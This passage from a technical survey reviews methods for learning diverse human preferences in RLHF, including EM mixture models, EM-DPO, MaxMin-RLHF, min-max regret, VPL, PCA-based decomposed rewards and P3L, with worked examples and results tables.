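Invariant methods fit one rule meant to hold for everybody. A mixture model instead fits a separate reward model to each of $K$ hidden types of annotator, and uses annotator identifiers to infer each annotator's type.

### The mixture likelihood

Suppose annotator $i$ makes $n_i$ choices, and let $m_{ij}^{(k)}$ be the margin on choice $j$ under type $k$'s reward model $r_k$. If the annotator belongs to type $k$, the probability of all their choices together is

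$$L_{ik} = \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} \sigma\big(m_{ij}^{(k)}\big).$$

Nobody has recorded the type, so the likelihood averages over the possibilities, using each type's share $\eta_k$ of the annotators:

$$\ell(\eta, r) = \sum_i \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k L_{ik}.$$

This is hard to maximise directly because the sum over types lies inside the logarithm, which ties all the reward models together. Expectation-maximization, a general method from 1977, replaces it with a lower bound that is easier to handle. For any positive weights $\gamma_{ik}$ that sum to 1 over the types,

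$$\log \sum_k \eta_k L_{ik} \;\ge\; \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \log \frac{\eta_k L_{ik}}{\gamma_{ik}},$$

since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$, given their choices. The algorithm therefore alternates between two steps:

1. In the expectation step, hold the reward models and shares fixed and compute
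$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{l} \eta_l L_{il}}.$$
2. In the maximization step, hold these probabilities fixed and update the shares and reward models:
$$\eta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}, \qquad r_k = \arg\min_{r} \sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j -\log \sigma(m_{ij}).$$

Each reward model minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, with each pair weighted by the probability that its annotator belongs to that model's type. The expectation step sets a lower bound equal to the likelihood at the current parameters, and the maximization step raises that bound, so the likelihood never falls.

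The derivation assumes that a person's choices are independent of one another once we know their type. It also assumes that the prompts a person sees don't depend on their type, so the probability of the prompts cancels out of $\gamma_{ik}$. Assigning prompts at random guarantees the second assumption, but it can fail when people write their own prompts.

### One assignment step

Suppose an annotator makes four choices. Type A's reward model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and type B's gives them 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.2688 for A and 0.036 for B, so the choices favour A by about 7.5 to 1. If the types are equally common, the probability of A is

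$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2688}{0.5 \times 0.2688 + 0.5 \times 0.036} = 0.88.$$

The next maximization step weights all four pairs by 0.88 when fitting A's reward model and by 0.12 when fitting B's. The third choice doesn't affect these weights because both types would make it equally often.

If only 20% of annotators belong to A, the same choices give a probability of 0.65 that the annotator belongs to A. With equal shares and only the first choice, the probability is 0.67. If a dataset had one choice per person, nearly every annotator's type would remain about this uncertain, even if the algorithm already had the right reward models.

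### Whole annotators or fractions

MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues' method for training on several groups' preferences, simplifies the expectation step. It assigns each annotator wholly to the type with the highest $L_{ik}$, then updates each reward model on the data from its own annotators. The algorithm doesn't track the share of annotators in each type, so it treats a rare type as no less likely than a common one. It would assign the annotator in the example to type A even if only 5% of people belonged to A, in which case the probability that this annotator belongs to A would be 0.28.

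Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, keep the fractional weights. Their method, EM-DPO, combines expectation-maximization with direct preference optimization, so it trains $K$ language models $\pi_k$ instead of $K$ reward models. The reward is implicit in how far each one has moved from the reference model, the language model before preference training:

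$$r_k(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. In the maximization step, each language model trains on all the pairs, weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$.

The choice between whole and fractional assignment matters most for small types. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators belong to type A, which picks the brief answer 60% of the time, and the other 900 belong to type B, which picks it 40% of the time. Each annotator makes 19 choices, and the algorithm is given both rates. The table shows how much weight A's model would receive from each group.

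| Assignment rule | From the 100 type A annotators | From the 900 type B annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, ignoring shares | 81 | 167 |
| Whole, using shares | 31 | 10 |
| Fractional | 40 | 60 |

If the rule ignores shares, two thirds of the people it puts in A are type B annotators who happened to pick the brief answer more often than usual. Using the shares produces a purer group but puts 69 of A's 100 real members in the majority group. Fractional weights don't separate individuals any better, but they add up to the right share, and the weighted average of the choices recovers A's true rate of 60%. More data per person helps all three rules. With 67 choices each, the rule that ignores shares would put about 95 of A's real members in A, along with 44 others.

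Chidambaram and colleagues argue that full expectation-maximization has better theoretical guarantees than whole assignment, but they don't compare the two in their experiments. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, which uses simulated robots. They point out that when a type temporarily has few members under whole assignment, its reward model overfits to them and distorts the next round of assignments. Their "leaky" version still assigns each user to one type but also counts the user's data towards the other types, with a weight $\nu$ below 1.

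Kim and colleagues tested the method on 30 simulated users who labelled short clips of movement as good or bad. On all four robots, the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users was higher than with strict whole assignment. The gain was small on three robots (for example, 0.574 against 0.565) and large on the fourth (0.481 against 0.364). Kim and colleagues suggest that fully fractional weights could blur the types, but did not test this.

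The same study supports fitting the types and the rewards together, rather than fitting a model to each person and then grouping the models. With 50 labels per user and five groups, the joint method had a silhouette score of 0.54. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer users are to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping separately fitted models scored 0.12, because each model had too little data to be accurate. The best alternative, which used the true features behind the users' preferences, scored 0.27. With two groups, that alternative did almost as well as the joint method (0.62 against 0.64).

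### Two groups with opposed instructions

To test whether their algorithm could recover hidden groups, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 60 training users, half from each of two groups. They tried three pairs of groups. In the first pair, which they had also used to test a single reward model, one group wanted answers fit for a schoolchild and the other wanted answers fit for a PhD student. The second pair wanted concise or very informative answers, and the third wanted friendly or unfriendly ones. The algorithm sorted the users and trained two reward models. After the fourth iteration, it had placed every user in the right group.

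This shows that the procedure works when the types are real and far apart, but the test was about as easy as possible. The algorithm was given the correct number of groups, two. The groups were equal in size, so ignoring their shares of the users did no harm. Each user followed a one-sentence instruction that conflicted with the other group's, and nobody held a mixed or intermediate view. If one group picks a given response 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time, a single choice shifts the odds of which group a user belongs to by a factor of 9. At rates of 60% and 40%, the factor is 1.5.

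Chakraborty and colleagues report clustering results only for the even mixture, not for the uneven mixtures on which a single reward model failed. Their test therefore doesn't show whether the algorithm can find a minority as small as those in the uneven mixtures.

### Four countries

Chidambaram and colleagues used a less artificial source of disagreement, GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey results by country on politics, religion, economics and similar topics. They simulated 1,500 training users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 questions. They drew the chosen response at random from the distribution of answers in the user's country, and picked another option at random as the rejected one. They did not give the algorithm the users' countries.

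After five rounds of expectation-maximization, they matched each country with the fitted language model that had the highest average margin on that country's test data. They compared the results with those of a single model trained on everyone's data, models trained using the true country labels, and a simpler method based on K-means. The simpler method clustered users whose preferred answers had similar text embeddings, then trained a separate model on each cluster.

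| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Accuracy, single model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy, EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy, K-means clusters | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy, true country labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| Margin, single model | 0.613 | 1.139 | 1.187 | 1.187 |
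| Margin, EM-DPO | 0.853 | 1.474 | 1.558 | 1.617 |
| Margin, true country labels | 0.733 | 1.302 | 1.233 | 1.183 |

EM-DPO was more accurate than the single model for Britain and Pakistan, and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Its average accuracy, weighted by the countries' shares, was only 0.3 points higher. Perfect labels would hardly have helped either, since the models trained on them beat the single model by less than a point on average. Either the four countries agree on most of these comparisons, or one model can learn most of what distinguishes them. If each accuracy was measured on the 256 evaluation examples that the paper lists, sampling error alone could also explain differences of this size. Britain is the smallest group, so a gain there is at least what one would hope for.

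The margins look much better for EM-DPO, which had higher ones in every country. Chidambaram and colleagues note that these even exceeded the margins of the models trained on true labels, and suggest that the algorithm found structure within the countries. This is possible, but doubling every reward also doubles the margins without changing any prediction. Longer training tends to make a model more confident, so higher margins with the same accuracy may only mean that the five rounds of EM-DPO amounted to more training.

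The simulation also made one of the algorithm's assumptions true by construction, because each user drew every answer independently from their country's distribution. Two simulated Mexicans therefore differed only by chance. Real Mexicans who oppose using the army against drug traffickers probably agree with one another on other questions too, so the strongest types in real data might cut across countries.

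### How many types to fit

Expectation-maximization does not estimate the number of types $K$. A model with more types can always fit the training choices at least as well, so comparing training likelihoods is not enough to choose $K$.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose $K$ on a validation set, which they suggest could hold extensive preference data from a small but diverse set of users. In their experiments, it contained data from each known group. Accuracy showed no trend as $K$ increased, so they relied on the margins, which peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that. Four is also the number of countries, but the procedure chose four types for a dataset built from three simulated personalities too, so it may find a useful number of models without finding the number of groups.

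One could instead hold out some annotators, infer each one's type from half of their choices and measure how well the fitted types predict the other half. This needs no group labels, and it penalises types that only fit noise. It still wouldn't prove that the types exist, because if people's preferences vary smoothly, adding types will keep improving the predictions as long as there is enough data to fit them. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, and defend discrete types as an approximation that is easier to interpret.

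Practical limits also constrain $K$. EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to $K$, since each type has its own language model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that training a reward model for each group can run short of data. Kim and colleagues let whoever deploys the system choose the number. Their example is a powered exoskeleton, which US regulators treat as a medical device, so a company may be able to afford to validate three control policies but not three hundred. Setting $K$ to three for this reason does not imply that the population has exactly three types.

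### Starting points and small types

Expectation-maximization never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a poor solution. For example, if all $K$ models start as identical copies of the reference model with equal shares, every annotator has a probability of $1/K$ of belonging to each type. Every model is then trained with the same weights on the data, so the models stay identical unless something, such as randomness in training, makes them differ.

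Chidambaram and colleagues start from the K-means clusters and list sensitivity to the starting point as a limitation. Starting from text embeddings groups people by similarities in their chosen responses, which may reflect the questions they saw as much as their values. The risk is small when prompts are assigned at random. If people wrote their own prompts, one initial cluster might contain mostly medical questions. Training would make its model better at predicting choices between medical answers, which would raise the likelihood of the choices made by people who ask such questions and keep them in the cluster. Running the algorithm from several starting points and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood reduces the risk from an unlucky start, but it doesn't prevent grouping by topic when that improves the fit.

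Small types are the most likely to be missed, because the gain in likelihood from giving a type its own model is roughly proportional to its share of the data. If three equally distinct groups make up 48%, 48% and 4% of annotators and $K$ is 2, the best fit will usually separate the two large groups and merge the small one with whichever it resembles more. Even if $K$ is 3, the third model may split a large group instead of fitting the small one.

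Absorption can also reinforce itself. If type A's share falls to 2%, the annotator with the four choices has only a 0.13 probability of belonging to it. Most of the weight on that annotator's choices then goes to B's model, which adapts to them slightly. A's model has less data to fit and predicts A's members less well, so their probabilities of belonging to A, and A's share, may fall further in the next round.

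Even with correct group labels, a small group would have a poor reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, assume that each annotator's group is known and show that the error bound for a separately trained reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data from that group. A group with 1% of the data therefore has a bound roughly ten times as large as one based on the whole dataset. When they repeated one of Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiments, the minority needed a share of about 20% before MaxMin-RLHF brought it to some form of parity with the majority.

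Their remedy is to learn one set of features from everybody's choices and fit separate weights on those features for each group. In one test, the majority wanted concise film reviews, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment and less about concision. With a minority of 1%, the shared features raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a model trained on the true rewards. The result was less consistent on mathematics problems, where the minority wanted detailed reasoning. Sharing raised the score from 0.137 to 0.288 at a minority share of 5%, but lowered it from 0.296 to 0.270 at 20%, so sharing can hurt a group that has enough data of its own.

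Sharing features could also make expectation-maximization more stable, because the reward model for a type with few members would no longer have to learn everything from their data. But it can't recover a type that the algorithm has already merged into another.

### Maximizing the lowest reward

A developer who has fitted several types could serve each user with the model for their type, but this requires some choices from every new user. Many products also have only one model for everybody, in which case the developer has to use the fitted types to guide a single language model $\pi$.

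MaxMin-RLHF does this by maximising the reward of whichever type is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{k} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term penalizes moving away from the reference model. At each iteration, the algorithm finds the type with the lowest value and takes one reinforcement learning step to improve that value.

In one pair of groups, one wanted answers for a schoolchild and the other wanted answers for a PhD student. Judging by each group's standard in turn, GPT-4 preferred the max-min model to the model before training 57.5% of the time for the schoolchild group and 60.0% for the PhD group. A model trained on a single reward scored 55.1% and 45.1% when the PhD group was outnumbered 10 to 1. But the clustering had used an even mixture, so it is fairer to compare the max-min model with one trained on a single reward from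 an even mixture, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so the PhD group's apparent gain of 8 points is encouraging but not conclusive. The max-min model also scored higher on all four figures for the other two pairs of groups.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the max-min rule as the extreme case of a family of rules for combining rewards. A developer could instead choose a rule from this family that gives the worst-off type extra weight, but not all the weight.

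### Minimizing the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues compare each type with what it could have had. The regret of type $k$ is the reward it loses because the developer uses $\pi$ instead of the type's own best model $\pi_k^*$:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k].$$

They minimise the largest regret, again with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Doing this exactly would require generating new responses throughout training and scoring them with all $K$ models. To reduce computation, they instead give each type a weight $w_k$ and each annotator a weight of $\sum_k w_k \gamma_{ik}$, train on the weighted pairs for a few batches, and then raise the weights of the types with the most regret.

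The two rules can disagree. Suppose the model must give one of three answers to a question:

| Answer | Type A's reward | Type B's reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret | Lowest reward if B's rewards rise by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Brief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The max-min rule picks the brief answer, which is B's favourite and A's least favourite. Min-max regret picks the medium one. If we add 3 to all of B's rewards, the max-min rule switches to the detailed answer, B's least favourite, although B's predicted choices stay the same. The data therefore can't determine which column of lowest rewards is right. Regret is a difference between rewards, so the added constant cancels. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about reward maximization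 in general, which needs an outside convention to fix the offset, such as a reward of zero for answering "I don't know".

A convention for setting the zero point of each type's reward can itself produce odd results. Suppose one fitted type consists of careless annotators who choose at random, so its reward model gives every response a score of zero. Suppose also that the developer shifts the other types' rewards so that the reference model's reward is zero for each of them. Training then cannot raise the lowest reward above zero, and any change incurs the penalty, so the max-min solution is to leave the language model exactly as it was. The careless type does not affect the min-max regret solution, because its regret is zero whatever the model does.

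Mukherjee and colleagues prove a related result, that the worst-off type under the max-min rule is the one whose preferences narrow down the possible responses the least. This can hold only if the offsets are fixed, because adding a constant to a type's rewards changes its lowest reward but not how selective it is.

Regret has weaknesses too, because it depends on the scale of the rewards, which in a Bradley–Terry model reflects how consistently people choose. If we multiply B's rewards in the table by four, its ranking of the answers stays the same, but the brief answer now has the smallest maximum regret. B's larger rewards might mean that its members care more, or only that they make fewer mistakes. Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025), in *Latent Preference Bandits*, raise a similar problem with numerical ratings, where two patients can prefer the same treatments but rate their symptoms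 on different scales. They define hidden types by the order of preferences alone, which avoids the problem of scale but discards the information needed to weigh one type's loss against another's.

Regret also depends on which responses are available. Suppose we add a fourth answer to the original table, with a reward of 5 for A and −2 for B. Neither rule would choose it, but it raises the best reward available to A, against which A's regret is measured, so min-max regret switches from the medium answer to the detailed one. Minimax regret has a longer history in work on learning one person's preferences. In that setting, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) similarly notes that a bound on regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another.

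On GlobalOpinionQA, the largest regret of any fitted type was 1.73 with the min-max method, 3.18 with a single model trained on everyone, and 3.54 when the fitted models were sampled uniformly. The worst-off type in each case was the one Chidambaram and colleagues match to Mexico. They assume that EM-DPO has identified the groups correctly, and they compute regret from the fitted models' own implicit rewards. If EM-DPO had merged a small group into a larger one, the small group's losses would not appear in these figures.

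## Placing annotators in a space of preferences instead of fixed types

A model with two types can't represent an annotator who falls between them. Suppose annotators differ only in the bonus they give to the longer response, and the bonuses are spread evenly from −2 to 2. Two fitted types would have bonuses of about 1 and −1. An annotator whose true bonus is 0 picks the longer response half the time on average, but after 67 choices, nearly half of such annotators will have a split of 37 to 30 or wider. A 37 to 30 split gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of one type, so the model assigns the annotator to that type with near certainty, even though the annotator is midway between the two.

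An alternative to fixed types is to give each annotator a vector of numbers, such as one weight for length and another for caution, and let the reward depend on it. Annotators can then differ by degrees, and the developer doesn't have to choose the number of types. But a vector is harder to estimate than a type, because all its coordinates have to be estimated from the same few choices by that annotator. The worst-group objective also requires groups, so a developer who wants to use it has to divide the space into groups.

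### Blends of shared components

Mixed-membership models stay closest to types. They keep a few shared components but let each person draw on several. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from pairwise comparisons*, built one for people who compare items from a fixed list. Each component $k$ has a reference ranking $s_k$ and produces a ranking $s$ with a probability proportional to

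$$\phi_k^{\,d(s,\,s_k)}, \qquad 0 \le \phi_k \le 1,$$

where $d$ counts the pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders. At $\phi_k = 0.5$, two neighbouring items keep their reference order two thirds of the time, and an item beats one eight places above it at most 3.4% of the time.

Person $i$ has a weight $\theta_{ik}$ on each component, and the weights sum to 1. For every comparison, the model draws a component according to these weights, draws a ranking from that component, and picks whichever item ranks higher. The chance that the person prefers item $a$ to item $b$ is therefore

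$$P_i(a \succ b) = \sum_k \theta_{ik}\, p_k(a \succ b).$$

If everyone's weight sits on a single component, this is a mixture of discrete types again.

To fit the model, Ding and colleagues adapt a method from topic models, which explain documents as blends of topics. They treat people as documents, the outcomes of comparisons as words, and components as topics. The algorithm analyses which outcomes occur together in the same person's choices. For each component, it needs a pair of items where that component favours one and all other components strongly favour the other. They prove that nearly all such models have these pairs when there are enough items relative to the number of components.

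Their guarantee requires many people but only a few comparisons from each. However, it covers only the shared components, and two choices aren't enough to determine one person's weights. The method also relies on the same items appearing repeatedly, whereas most pairs of language model responses appear only once.

An annotator's weights average the components' choice probabilities rather than their rewards. Suppose one component scores response A four points above B and the other scores them equally. An annotator with equal weights picks A 74% of the time, the average of 98% and 50%. Averaging the rewards instead would give a gap of two points, and the annotator would pick A 88% of the time. Averaging probabilities describes someone who switches between two outlooks from one choice to the next, while averaging rewards describes someone with a single intermediate view.

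Mixture-of-experts reward models also blend components, but a network called a router sets the weights based on the prompt rather than the person. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained such models on SHP without subject labels and examined what the components represented. With the usual objective, the router weighted the components almost equally, and only 60.8% of the prompts that gave a component the most weight came from its main subject. Penalizing spread-out weights and similar components raised this to 84.8% but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Recombining the components to fit a new preference from 50 examples then raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 without the penalties. But the components trained with the penalties corresponded to academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions, so they divided prompts by subject rather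 than annotators by outlook.

### Encoding an annotator's choices

Variational Preference Learning, or VPL, learns to turn a person's choices into a vector. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe the following procedure:

1. Take a few choices $D_i$ by annotator $i$ and convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
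2. Feed the embeddings and choices to an encoder, which outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution $q(z \mid D_i)$ over the annotator's vector $z$.
3. Draw a value of $z$ and give it to the reward model, which now computes $r(x,y,z)$.
4. Train the encoder and reward model together to predict the annotator's choices.

If $m(z)$ is the margin under vector $z$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid D_i)}\big[\log \sigma(m(z))\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

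The last term penalises the encoder for moving an annotator's distribution away from a standard normal distribution shared by all annotators. The encoder can produce a new annotator's vector from their answers to a few questions, without further training.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated annotators who judged responses from UltraFeedback by a single attribute. With two types of annotator, one judging by helpfulness and the other by honesty, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. VPL still beat the single model when 25% of a new annotator's answers were flipped.

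Poddar and colleagues tested their method under favourable conditions, removing the pairs on which all the types agreed and drawing each annotator's two to eight questions from a small shared set. They compare this to asking each user part of a fixed survey. Most preference datasets are not collected this way.

### When the reward ignores the latent variable

The encoder can reduce its penalty to zero by giving every annotator the same standard normal distribution. The vector is then pure noise, so the reward model predicts best by ignoring it. While the reward model ignores the vector, nothing in training pushes the encoder to make it informative. Training can therefore end with a single reward model that treats all annotators alike, a failure called posterior collapse.

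Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this failure in VPL. One of their tests counts a coordinate of the vector as active if its mean varies noticeably from one annotator to another. These results are for an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated annotators from UltraFeedback:

| | Accuracy, two types | Active coordinates, two types | Accuracy, four types | Active coordinates, four types |
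|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided method | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types, VPL had no active coordinates at any of three penalty strengths, for this model or a smaller one. With two types, most coordinates were active, but VPL was no more accurate than the single model. Annotators' vectors can evidently differ a lot without helping to predict their choices.

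This seems hard to reconcile with VPL's 25-point advantage in the original test. A single reward model scores 50% when two equally common types disagree about every pair, so a score of 62.6% means the types agreed on some of Kim and Kim's pairs or one type supplied more of them. Pairs on which everyone agrees give no information about an annotator's type, and the reward model can predict them without the vector. The studies also used different language models, so the difference in pairs may be only part of the explanation.

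Kim and Kim's other test reverses all of an annotator's choices, creating an imaginary person with opposite preferences. The mean vector changed sign in a run that had not collapsed but stayed where it was in a collapsed run. Their swap-guided method trains the encoder to make this sign change and allows distributions more complex than the normal distribution. On the four types, the more complex distributions alone gave 59.1% accuracy with 11% of coordinates active. Adding the sign-change training raised accuracy to 62.1% and active coordinates to 94%. When each annotator supplied only two to four pairs, the smaller model's lead over a single reward model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2.

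### Reading clusters off the vectors

To recover groups, one can run a clustering algorithm such as K-means on the annotators' mean vectors. Poddar and colleagues, and Kim and Kim, instead projected the vectors onto a plane and coloured each point by the simulated annotator's known type. Real annotators' types are unknown, so their points can't be coloured this way, and K-means returns as many clusters as the developer requests. If length bonuses are spread evenly from −2 to 2 and the developer requests two clusters, K-means will split the population near 0, separating people with bonuses of −0.1 and 0.1 even though they are almost identical.

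Distances are unreliable when each person has made few choices. The two types from earlier, which pick the brief answer 60% and 40% of the time, are 20 points apart. But the observed rates of two annotators of the same type will differ by more than 20 points about 72% of the time after 4 choices each, 25% after 19, and 2% after 67. Extra coordinates add noise to the distance even when the types don't differ on them. VPL's penalty reduces this noise by pulling the vectors of people with few choices towards the centre, but those people may then form a cluster only because they made few choices.

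When annotators answer different questions, VPL's vectors may group them by topic instead of by values, because its encoder receives the text of the responses along with the choices. The K-means clusters that EM-DPO starts from may have the same problem.

The swap test suggests a partial remedy. If we encode an annotator's real choices and then the same choices reversed, any part that depends only on the questions is the same in both vectors. Taking half the difference between the vectors removes that part, and we could cluster what remains. Kim and Kim use the same subtraction inside their model, though not to form clusters. The subtraction can't make up for missing evidence, since choices between medical answers may reveal little about someone's taste in poetry.

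### Principal components of response differences

Decomposed Reward Models start from pairs instead of people. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use a frozen model to turn each prompt and response into an embedding $\phi(x,y)$. Their method then has four steps:

1. For each pair, subtract the rejected embedding from the chosen one: $\delta_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \phi(x_i,y_i^-)$.
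2. Apply principal component analysis to these differences. It finds perpendicular directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$, ordered by how much the differences vary along them. They are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$ when the average difference is zero.
3. Treat each direction as a reward model, $r_j(x,y) = w_j^\top \phi(x,y)$.
4. For a new user, compute each reward model's average Bradley–Terry loss $L_j$ on a few of their choices, and combine the reward models with weights
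$$k_j = \frac{e^{-L_j}}{\sum_l e^{-L_l}}.$$

The weighting rule is adapted from *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), which adds up the losses instead of averaging them. If one reward model's loss is lower than another's by 0.2 per choice, averaging always gives it 1.2 times the weight of the other. Adding gives it 2.7 times the weight after 5 choices and 20 times after 15, so the weights depend on the amount of evidence. Neither rule can fit a user whose preferences no combination of the reward models can express.

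Luo and colleagues tested the method on benchmark categories such as humour and scientific rigour, treating each category as a user. With five examples per category and a 2-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for a single trained reward model. Random directions weighted in the same way reached 84.8%, so most of the gain on this model came from having many directions to choose from. The principal components had a clearer advantage on an 8-billion-parameter model, scoring 93.1% compared with 87.5% for the best random directions.

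### Variation between responses and disagreement between people

The annotators' choices have little influence on the components. Reversing a choice turns $\delta$ into $-\delta$, which leaves $\delta\delta^\top$ unchanged, so $\Sigma$ would be the same if the annotators had made the opposite choice on every pair or chosen by flipping coins. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average difference first. That average does depend on the choices, but it reflects the annotators' overall tendency, not how they differ from one another.

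Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical link between the components and preferences, arguing that a trained reward direction roughly satisfies the equation for an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. But when the average difference is zero and margins are small,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(w^\top\delta)\big] \approx -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{8}\,w^\top\Sigma\, w.$$

Among directions of equal length, this is highest for the one with the least variance, so the argument is no reason to prefer the leading components.

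The components describe the responses. *From Weights to Words* (2026), a paper on expressing preference models in natural language, notes that if two options are drawn independently at random, the covariance of their difference is exactly twice the covariance of the options' embeddings.

Disagreement between people is a separate quantity. Suppose annotator $i$ has a weight vector $v_i$, so their margin on a pair is $v_i^\top\delta$, and let $V$ be the covariance of these vectors across annotators. The variance of the margin from person to person is then

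$$\operatorname{Var}_i\big(v_i^\top\delta\big) = \delta^\top V\,\delta.$$

We cannot determine $V$ from $\Sigma$. For example, suppose the variance across responses is 9 for length and 0.25 for tone. All annotators give length the same weight, but half give a warm tone a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2. Length then accounts for 97% of the variation between responses but none of the disagreement between annotators. A developer who kept only the leading component would discard tone, the only feature the annotators disagree about.

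If the dataset identifies annotators and includes enough choices from each, one could estimate each annotator's weights and apply principal component analysis to those instead of to the responses. Without identifiers, a component that explains much of the variation among responses might still match a disagreement between annotators, but that depends on which responses the dataset contains.

### P3L and control tasks

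*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents P3L, a method that applies principal component analysis to anonymous comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Each trajectory is a recording of what a simulated robot or car did.

A network first learns to represent partly masked trajectories. Further training pulls together the embeddings of two differently masked copies of the same trajectory and pushes apart those of different trajectories. This stage uses neither choices nor identifiers. P3L then finds the principal components of the differences between chosen and rejected trajectories. It keeps each direction and its reverse, because one user may want more of what another wants less of.

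A new user's weights come from the same averaging rule as in Decomposed Reward Models. The weight on a direction divided by the weight on its reverse equals $e$ raised to the user's average margin along that direction. If the average margin is 1, the direction gets 2.7 times the weight of its reverse, whether the user has answered 15 questions or 180. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy, the rule that controls the robot, to maximise the combined reward.

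A second version uses annotator identifiers when learning the embedding, pulling together trajectories that the same annotator chose and pushing apart those that different annotators chose. The table compares the versions on a robot arm with four possible goals and a kitchen robot with two to four possible tasks. Policy results are average scores for the arm and success rates for the kitchen robot.

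| | Arm | Kitchen, 2 tasks | Kitchen, 3 tasks | Kitchen, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, anonymous P3L | 93.5% | 90.4% | 82.7% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy, P3L with identifiers | 93.0% | 100% | 84.1% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy, VPL | 52.0% | 50.4% | 51.4% | 51.7% |
| Policy, anonymous P3L | 28.6 | 33.4% | 24.3% | 4.6% |
| Policy, P3L with identifiers | 31.7 | 83.4% | 79.9% | 66.1% |
| Policy, VPL | 20.4 | 36.3% | 13.4% | 10.3% |

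VPL predicted choices in these tasks no better than a single reward model, even though it had identifiers. Kalra and colleagues also report posterior collapse in some VPL runs, but they describe an encoder that began to output invalid numbers. This is a different fault from a reward model that does not use a valid vector.

Anonymous P3L does well on the arm, probably because trajectories differ mainly in where the arm goes, which is also what the users disagree about. It reached 94.3% accuracy even for users whose goal no training annotator had shared. This makes sense if the components describe movement, since the method then doesn't need training data from anyone with that goal.

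Every simulated user wanted only one goal or task, so these tests don't show whether P3L can place someone between two goals. That ability is the main reason to prefer vectors to types. The new users also answered 60 questions for the arm and 180 for the four kitchen tasks, far more than the median of 19 in PRISM.

Accuracy on recorded pairs did not guarantee success in the kitchen tasks. With three tasks, removing the identifiers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points but cut the success rate from 79.9% to 24.3%. For the user who wanted the light switch flipped, anonymous P3L predicted 84.0% of choices correctly, yet the robot trained on its reward never flipped the switch. With identifiers, the robot flipped it 97.0% of the time. The anonymous reward may have relied on movements that accompanied success in the recordings but that the robot could easily make without completing the task.

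## What binary choices can reveal about hidden types

Two populations with very different preferences can produce exactly the same anonymous choices, and then no algorithm can tell them apart, however many pairs it has. Chidambaram and colleagues, who developed EM-DPO, prove that this can happen when each person makes only one choice between two responses.

### Opposite types cancel out

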